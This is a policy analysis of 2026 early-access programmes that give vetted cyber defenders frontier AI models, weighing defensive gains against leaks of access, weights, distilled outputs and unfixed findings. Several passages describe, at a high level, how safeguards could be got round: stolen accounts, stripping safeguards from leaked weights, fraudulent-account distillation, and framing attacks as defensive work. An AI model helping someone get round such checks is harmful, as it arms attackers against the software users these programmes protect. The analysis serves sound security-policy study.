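# Widening defenders' early access to frontier AI models: the security gained and the leak risk added

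## What is early access for defenders, and what can leak from it?

In an early-access programme, the developer of an AI model gives chosen defenders the model, or a less restricted version of it, before other people can have it. The recipients, which can be organisations or individuals, use the model to find and repair security flaws in software. One example is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic began in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Such a programme helps defenders during the exclusive window, the period when they have a capability that attackers lack.

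A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do things its owner never meant to allow, such as handing over data or running a stranger's commands. An exploit is the code or steps that take advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines where someone has installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about.

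Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in much the same way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, lists code comprehension, tireless parallel search and tool use as model properties that help both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's announcement, reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it, but an attacker who ran the same search first could have used it to crash firewalls.

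Once a flaw is found, an attacker needs only one working exploit, but a defender needs a patch that breaks nothing else and then needs everyone to install it, which is slow. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that developers have to test patches for conflicts, and cites a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. Administrators then have to test the patch again while keeping their own services running. Ee and Kraprayoon judge that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. If everyone got a model like Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could be exploiting the flaws it finds while defenders were still testing patches.

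A head start lets defenders do some of the slow work before the capability spreads. Ee and Kraprayoon liken it to an "adaptation buffer", other researchers' term for the gap between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Much of the case for early access rests on the expectation that this gap will be short whatever the developer does, which Anthropic gave as a reason for acting when it launched the programme. The buffer also delays the model's other benefits, makes the developer's claims about the model hard to check, and divides organisations into those that have the tool and those that do not.

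What can leak depends largely on how recipients reach the model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. When recipients use an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on the machines of the developer or a cloud company, and recipients send requests and receive answers over the network. The developer can therefore log requests, limit their number and close accounts. Adding a recipient creates another set of logins but no new copy of the weights. Glasswing's participants reach Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's API or cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

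### Differential access

Early access is one tool within a wider strategy called "differential access", which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Shaun Ee and co-authors named the strategy in *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One of the report's suggestions was a common rule among AI developers that would give major software makers 90 days with a new model to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. More generally, the report sets out three approaches ranging from open to closed, with more closed approaches for riskier capabilities.

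*Promote access* is for lower-risk capabilities, roughly those that freely downloadable models already have. Attackers can get these anyway, so withholding them mostly hurts defenders. The developer opens the model to everyone, may publish the weights, and can subsidise defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it.

*Manage access* is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks who its users are and gives some of them more access than others. In the report's example, the makers of major operating systems get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security vendors and independent researchers can use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not to produce a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against work that could help an attacker.

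*Deny by default* is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as a system that would give a poorly funded criminal group the hacking skills of a state. The developer admits a very small number of defenders after rigorous vetting. It can also keep the model to itself, run it on defenders' behalf and share the findings with them. Even here, the authors want defenders to have the advantage, because refusing all access risks an "offensive overhang", in which defenders go without the tool while adversaries build or steal one.

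The paper places a model on the scale by its skill at cyber tasks, which stands in for risk because real-world danger is hard to estimate directly. It rates that skill using levels from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The levels run from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and a model's highest score in any area sets its overall level, so a model that rates 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. A developer then weighs how much each candidate defender matters to everyone else's security, and how well that defender could protect and use what it received.

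That last test is needed because organisations with privileged access become valuable targets, as the report warns. The report's list of further research includes whether attackers would respond to such a scheme by hacking the defenders it favours.

### Four kinds of leak

Four kinds of leak can end a period of exclusive access early. They differ in what the outsider obtains and in what the developer can still do about it.

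| Leak | What the outsider gains | Can the developer revoke it? | How much of the window ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access leak: someone who was not admitted uses the restricted model | The recipient's level of access, within the developer's limits | Yes, once it notices | All of it against that outsider, while the access lasts |
| Weight leak: someone obtains a copy of the weights | The whole model, with no supervision | No | All of it, against everyone who gets a copy |
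| Distillation: someone trains another model on the restricted model's outputs | Some of its abilities, in a model of their own | Only further collection | Usually part, after a delay for training |
| Finding leak: details of an unfixed vulnerability get out | Knowledge of particular flaws | No, but a patch makes it worthless | The part that concerns the affected software |

An access leak may begin with a stolen password or an employee who lends out a login. The model still runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so closing the account stops the intruder from using it. The damage depends mostly on how long the intruder went unnoticed, and they keep any vulnerabilities and exploits the model produced in that time. Closing accounts also works less well when a banned user can return under another name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)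 describes resellers of access to its commercial models who replaced each banned account with a new one, including one who ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A programme with a few dozen vetted companies should largely avoid this problem, but one that admits thousands of individuals may not.

A weight leak is worse in nearly every respect. RAND, a US research organisation, warned in 2024 that a thief with the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The developer's logs and usage caps would no longer apply, because requests would not pass through its machines. The thief could also remove the safeguards trained into the model and share the unrestrained version. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, this takes relatively few additional training examples and leaves the model's abilities intact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on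 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of risk irreversible once a developer has released weights, and the same would be true if a thief published them. If the thief kept the copy secret, defenders would lose their head start only against that thief, but a capable state might be the adversary that mattered most.

The risk that someone steals the model's weights depends mainly on how many places hold them and how secure those places are. More recipients add little to this risk if they all use the model through an API. If a developer let recipients run the model on their own machines, each recipient would be another place to steal the weights from.

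Distillation lies between an access leak and a weight leak. An outsider sends the model many carefully chosen requests, saves the answers and uses them to train another model. Labs legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling somebody else's model without permission requires accounts and a large volume of requests. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Some of the requests had Claude write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes good training material. Collection can also begin soon after a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

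Those campaigns ran against models on general sale, where fraudulent accounts could hide among ordinary customers. Millions of exchanges would be harder to hide in a small programme, although a security company that legitimately scans huge amounts of code also sends many requests. Once the developer notices, it can cut off access, but it cannot recall the answers already saved or the model trained on them. Anthropic thinks such a model is unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards. It is less certain how much of the original's skill the model would inherit. How much of the early-access window is lost would depend on how well it reproduces the rarer abilities, such as chaining several flaws into one attack.

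In a finding leak, an outsider may get a bug report, an exploit written to prove that a flaw is real, or a list of flaws awaiting repair, without ever using the model. The leak can't be undone, but each finding loses its value against a machine once that machine has the patch. The exposure is therefore greatest when discovery is far ahead of repair. Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days from its first few weeks of using Mythos Preview. For many that were still unpatched, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the details but will later prove that Anthropic had them. Maintainers need the details to write a patch, however, so someone outside the AI developer always holds them for a while.

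One kind of leak can lead to another. An intruder who gets into a recipient's account can save the model's answers for distillation. An intruder on the recipient's network may find the recipient's list of unfixed flaws without logging in to the model.

### Diffusion, which needs no leak

Even if nobody leaks anything, the window closes because of diffusion, the spread of a capability through rival or openly downloadable models. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that downloadable models trail the best ones by about eight months. A rival developer could match the capability sooner. Neither vetting recipients nor admitting fewer of them slows diffusion.

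Diffusion therefore limits how much of their head start defenders can lose to any leak. Suppose a freely downloadable model as capable as the restricted one will appear in month eight. Defenders would then lose at most six months of their head start if the weights leaked in month two, and at most one month if they leaked in month seven.

Distillation and diffusion are hard to tell apart in practice. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot AI of training its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, puts the two models close together, at 158 and 163 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, but cautions that such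 scores cannot separate copied ability from a company's own engineering. So some of what looks like ordinary diffusion is probably distillation from models that anyone could buy. A programme's recipients bear no responsibility for that part, and matter only where the copied answers came from the restricted model.

### The trade-off

Each additional defender given early access brings software that it knows and can repair, and people to check what the model reports, but also adds logins that can be stolen and another place where unfixed findings are stored. There is some evidence that access helps. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, and found no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. This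 supports giving some defenders access, but the study compares firms inside the programme with firms outside it, so it doesn't show how much another recipient would add. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) looks for a middle ground, since a closed model limits the defensive gain to those one vendor chooses, and a widely available one makes attackers' experiments cheaper. How many defenders to include depends on how fast the gain from each additional recipient shrinks, and on how much each one raises the chance that existing recipients lose their head start early.

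## Who has been let in so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI ran the two main early-access programmes of 2026. Anthropic offered its strongest model only to about 50 organisations it had picked. OpenAI asked defenders to prove who they were, and relaxed the restrictions on its models in stages for those who did. The two programmes have since become more alike. By October, both companies offered several levels of access and were working with security firms to build the models into products. These products let an organisation receive a model's findings without being able to give it instructions.

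### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners. They were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under Anthropic's announced terms, members would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and would share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

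Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split evenly among the first 50 or so members. After that, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, could apply for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

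The programme roughly quadrupled on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and the second was meant to fill those gaps. Many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them based on whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not specify these.

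Anthropic did not name the new members either, so the public list is incomplete. BT, a telecoms operator, was the first UK firm to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Unnamed sources told CyberScoop that the cloud security firm Netskope and the data management firm Rubrik had also joined (*Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But ENISA may not have had it yet, since The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* described its terms as still under negotiation. Without a full list, outsiders can't judge how well the whole group protects its logins and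 the flaws it has found but not yet fixed.

Demand for access far exceeded supply. Organisations spent the first two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and more than 200 companies and governments had it after the June expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, so Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

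#### From a closed model to a restricted version

In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted defenders and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 blocked "dual-use" cyber work, meaning work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work.

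Outsiders have since been able to use the same underlying model as Glasswing's members, apart from an interruption that the US government ordered that month. Only safeguards block them from using its strongest cyber skills. Someone who reliably bypassed those safeguards could get much of what members have without stealing anything from them.

Anthropic then began to offer the model's results more widely than access to the model itself. It reasoned that the riskiest behaviour happens when users can steer a model directly, and that the danger is much lower if they receive only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. From 21 August, business customers on its Claude Enterprise plan could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit.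 *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes Anthropic's work with security vendors to run Mythos 5 inside their products in the same way. Anthropic was still adding Glasswing members in collaboration with the US government, though it gave no new total.

Customers who receive only outputs are not full recipients, and a thief gains much less from one of their logins. But they still hold findings about unfixed flaws in their own code, which could leak.

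#### Glasswing becomes a tier

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The programme had previously given vetted security teams fewer blocks on the less restricted Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet model lines, but no access to Mythos. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams apply for the tier that suits their work. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

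*Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the other two tiers as Defense Access and Red Team Access. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to test it. To get access, organisations must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) mentions exceptions for certain customers and models.

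In one respect this was a bigger change than the June expansion, because any qualifying security team can apply to the new programme, whereas Glasswing's members were organisations that Anthropic had judged critical to everyone else. Two days later Anthropic (2026) added help for defenders who may lack the staff to use such access well. One scheme sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Another gives open-source projects free, regular scans, so their maintainers do not have to run a model.

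### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with the problem that a request rarely reveals its purpose. A developer might ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" to fix them, and an attacker might use the same words about code they hope to break into. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses separate automated classifiers to flag suspicious activity, but these safeguards also hinder legitimate security work.

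OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, announced a pilot that took into account who was making a request as well as what they asked for. People who verified their identity would face fewer obstacles. Researchers and teams who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits, aimed at teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

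A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI said it was scaling up its access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. These figures describe planned growth, not people already admitted. The company also added levels for users willing to prove that they worked as defenders. The highest levels would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. It can also analyse compiled software, the form in which most programs reach customers, without the source code. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI also warned that it might limit use of the model where it can't see how people use it, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data.

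By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access, which it illustrated by requesting a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A defender might need such an exploit to check that a patch has worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live website, it refused and offered to help check the user's own systems. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, wrote the tools for the live attack and tested them on a practice machine.

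OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, and The Hacker News (2026) dates its release to June. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its recipients could therefore use skills already in a public model in ways that others were not permitted to, whereas Glasswing's first members had a model whose skills Anthropic offered nowhere else.

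#### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak, with two tiers open to approved individuals and organisations. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, gives them GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the outer layer of safeguards that screens cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for teams whose authorised work includes writing exploits or attacking systems to test them. Applicants to either tier must verify their identity, secure their accounts and make legal declarations. OpenAI restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do.

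OpenAI measured how often each model would carry out openly offensive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and Blue access raised that only to 2.0%, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose frequent refusals had drawn complaints from researchers.

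Despite those numbers, a stolen Blue account could still be useful to an attacker. The test measured how willing the model was to help, and Blue supports work that attackers also need, such as finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports another test, in which models had to turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Under the standard limit on the number of steps, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber. An intruder who described an attack as defensive work might therefore get substantial help from a Blue account.

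OpenAI had a more dangerous model than GPT-5.6-Cyber, called Astra. Days before GPT-5.6-Cyber launched in August, OpenAI delayed Astra after it reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported. GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached "high", the level below. In September OpenAI set limits on Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in early November, and OpenAI again limited it to vetted defenders in Daybreak Red. Security teams at Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are using it, according to *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026). Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also among Glasswing's launch partners. Adding up the two programmes' lists would therefore overstate how many defenders have access, and a break-in at either firm could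 expose accounts on both programmes.

### The programmes side by side

| Date (2026) | Programme | Recipients | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber, pilot (OpenAI) | Verified individuals, and teams by invitation | Fewer blocks on security work; more permissive models by invitation |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
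| 14 April | Trusted Access for Cyber, expanded | Planned to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Fewer blocks; GPT-5.4-Cyber at the highest levels |
| 7 May | Trusted Access for Cyber, preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing, expanded | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 10 August | Daybreak (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards. Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber |
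| 21 August | Claude Security (Anthropic) | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos 5's findings and suggested patches, without direct use of the model |
| 6 October | Cyber Verification Program, expanded (Anthropic) | Qualifying security teams in three tiers, one of which takes in Glasswing's members | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer blocks |
| Early November | Daybreak Red | Vetted defenders, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks | GPT-6 Cyber |

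OpenAI and Anthropic originally disagreed partly about who should choose which defenders get access. OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to select users mostly through clear criteria and automated identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic chose the users itself, and considered how much damage an attack on the applicant's software would cause.

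If Anthropic judges well, its approach gives logins to the organisations where each will do the most good. Anthropic can also examine 200 organisations more closely than OpenAI can examine thousands of people. But every member of the original Glasswing had the same powerful model, so a thief would have gained as much from the two-hundredth login as from the first. A graded programme like OpenAI's can grow mostly at its lower levels, where a stolen account gives a thief less. Its weakness is that an identity check can't establish what someone intends to do, which is presumably why OpenAI adds monitoring and demands more proof at the higher levels.

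Neither design deals fully with defenders who have little money or time. O'Shei objects that open-source projects "do not run on corporate defense budgets", although the large companies inside these programmes depend on their code. Gated access could leave independent maintainers with large numbers of machine-generated bug reports and no comparable tools for handling them. The objection has some force, but both companies offer free scanning to open-source projects. OpenAI said in April that its scanning had reached more than 1,000 of them, and Anthropic launched its scans in October.

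### A pause on general release

People in these programmes may now have access to new models for longer before the public does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a US law on frontier AI and said that Anthropic, the company he leads, had already paused the general release of new frontier models, among other steps. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and it has already delayed some launches.

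Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty in June, when it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos with its cyber abilities intact.

The pause is separate from another delay described in the same essay, which moves the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January at the earliest. The pause also does not affect existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, remain available.

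Anthropic could give its verified security teams the models it is holding back from everyone else, since it promised them "new models moving forward" in October and the pause applies to general release. If it does, each month of the pause would extend those teams' exclusive access. It would also allow more time for a leak and make defenders outside the programme wait longer for the same tools.

The speed at which other developers catch up still limits how long defenders can keep their head start. Amodei says leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that some of them could release those models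 without safeguards against misuse.

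## What does each added recipient contribute to defence?

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if someone confirms that the flaw is real, writes a patch and releases it, and the people who run the software then install it. What a recipient adds depends on which of these steps it can carry out, and for whose software.

### From a scan to a safer machine

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the sequence for the Firefox browser. Mozilla's engineers built a "harness", a program that gives a model instructions and tools and collects its findings. They ran many copies of the model at once, each on its own temporary virtual machine, and told each one to look for bugs in a particular file. The model could write and run tests to check suspected bugs, which eliminated plausible but wrong guesses.

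Staff then filtered out bugs they already knew about, judged how serious the rest were, wrote and reviewed patches, tested them and managed their release. More than 100 people contributed code. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

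Mozilla bases a high rating on how the browser crashes and doesn't usually build an exploit to check, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have taken over someone's computer with that bug alone. Firefox also confines web pages to a "sandbox", a process with few privileges, so a real attack generally needs several bugs in a row. Still, the bugs were more serious than they first looked from outside, and Mozilla's breakdown puts two-thirds of the 271 in the high category. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official advisory credited only three entries to Claude and took this as a sign that many of the others were minor, but Mozilla later explained that it bundles bugs found in-house into a few large entries.

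It is harder to say how much of this was due to the restricted model. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 as it had for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that anyone could use. But Mozilla had also improved its methods, and it credits both the better models and the better harness. According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271 vulnerabilities. So the model seems to have made expert searching much faster and cheaper, but it may not have found anything that people couldn't.

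Finally, Firefox's users had to install the new version. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

### Where each kind of recipient acts

Mozilla could do everything except install the fixes on users' machines, because it owns the code and employs people who know it. A maker of widely used software can protect all of its users with one fix. Anthropic gives the example of wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which could have let an attacker make a fake bank site look legitimate. The patch protects every device that receives it from this attack. Fixes can reach customers even more directly when a company runs its own software as a service. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies'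 websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its customers mostly don't have to install anything when the flaw is on Cloudflare's own servers.

A security vendor that learns what an attack on a flaw looks like can update its products to detect or block that attack for all its customers, even before a patch exists. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing some recipients for this reach, such as managed security providers, cloud companies and content delivery networks. Vendors also need to fix their own products, which often sit at the edge of a network and have broad access to what is inside. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in such devices.

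US federal agencies are themselves responsible for "government off-the-shelf" software, which no vendor will repair for them, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Glasswing's work on code from commercial vendors and open-source maintainers doesn't cover this software. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want agencies to use AI to find and fix flaws in it, and to try automated penetration testing, in which an authorised system attacks a network to see how far it can get. Finding and fixing flaws is much like Mozilla's work. Penetration testing can also reveal errors in how an agency has set up software that someone else wrote.

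Hospitals and utilities mostly run equipment and programs made by other companies, and they usually can't rewrite the code. They can install patches, correct their own settings, replace old machines and watch for intruders. Even patching is difficult, because their systems have to run all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that patching everything would be disruptive and often unnecessary. These operators need help deciding which flaws matter most in their own setting and what to do when they can't patch, such as cutting a vulnerable machine off from the internet. A model could help with this, but the work differs from searching source code for unknown bugs, and most of the published results barely cover it. One exception comes from a bank in Glasswing, where Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

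### How many findings have become fixes?

After about a month, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, an average of about 200 each. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these had been rated high or critical so far. Only some partners had answered the survey behind this figure, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

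The 129,000 can't be compared directly with the earlier 10,000, which left out moderate and low-severity flaws. It also counts all the flaws that partners verified, whether or not they fixed them. Some fixes seem to have followed. One release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. But these two examples don't show what share of the 129,000 has been fixed.

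The open-source work has a public record that goes further. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of what its models have found in open-source projects and what happened next. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
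| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, so not every report went through the outside review. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all candidates. The dashboard can't show how many people have installed those patches.

When Anthropic first published such figures in May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity bugs. Anthropic said the number was low because it was still early in the usual 90-day period for making a fix, some patches appear without announcement, and open-source maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason still partly applies. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that 9.8% of 26,153 findings, or a little over 2,500, had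 reached maintainers. About half of the reports counted in November were therefore no more than two months old, and the share that maintainers eventually patch should be higher than 12%.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". He complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details. Garrity, of the vulnerability research firm VulnCheck, has since checked the separate ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes there, against 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches, which may account for some of the gap. By either count, maintainers had not fixed the great majority of the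 flaws Anthropic reported.

#### How serious are the flaws?

Anthropic's models tend to overrate the severity of what they find. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62%. Garrity found a wider gap between Claude's ratings and those of maintainers. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

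The experience of curl, a widely used tool for moving data across the internet, helps to explain how a report can be accurate and still matter little. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), they judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

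Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 94% of findings that the outside firms confirm for Anthropic. But only 11% described a vulnerability as curl's maintainers define one. A rate above 90% is therefore about right for the share of reports that identify a real problem, but far too high for the share that an attacker could use. The curl reports may understate the usual share of vulnerabilities, because the project recently raised its bar for what counts and the model itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

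VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That doesn't necessarily follow, because early access is meant to fix flaws before attackers use them. If a programme worked perfectly, attackers would also exploit few of the flaws it found. The low number is somewhat reassuring about the findings already published, but it doesn't show which flaws were harmless and which were dangerous but fixed in time by maintainers.

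### Is access or labour the bottleneck?

People are clearly the bottleneck in securing open-source code. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a backlog of over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. After a report goes out, a high- or critical-severity bug still takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

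Patching is faster when an organisation repairs its own code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using its Claude Security product with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on a careful exchange of confidential reports. Mozilla's 271 fixes fit the same pattern.

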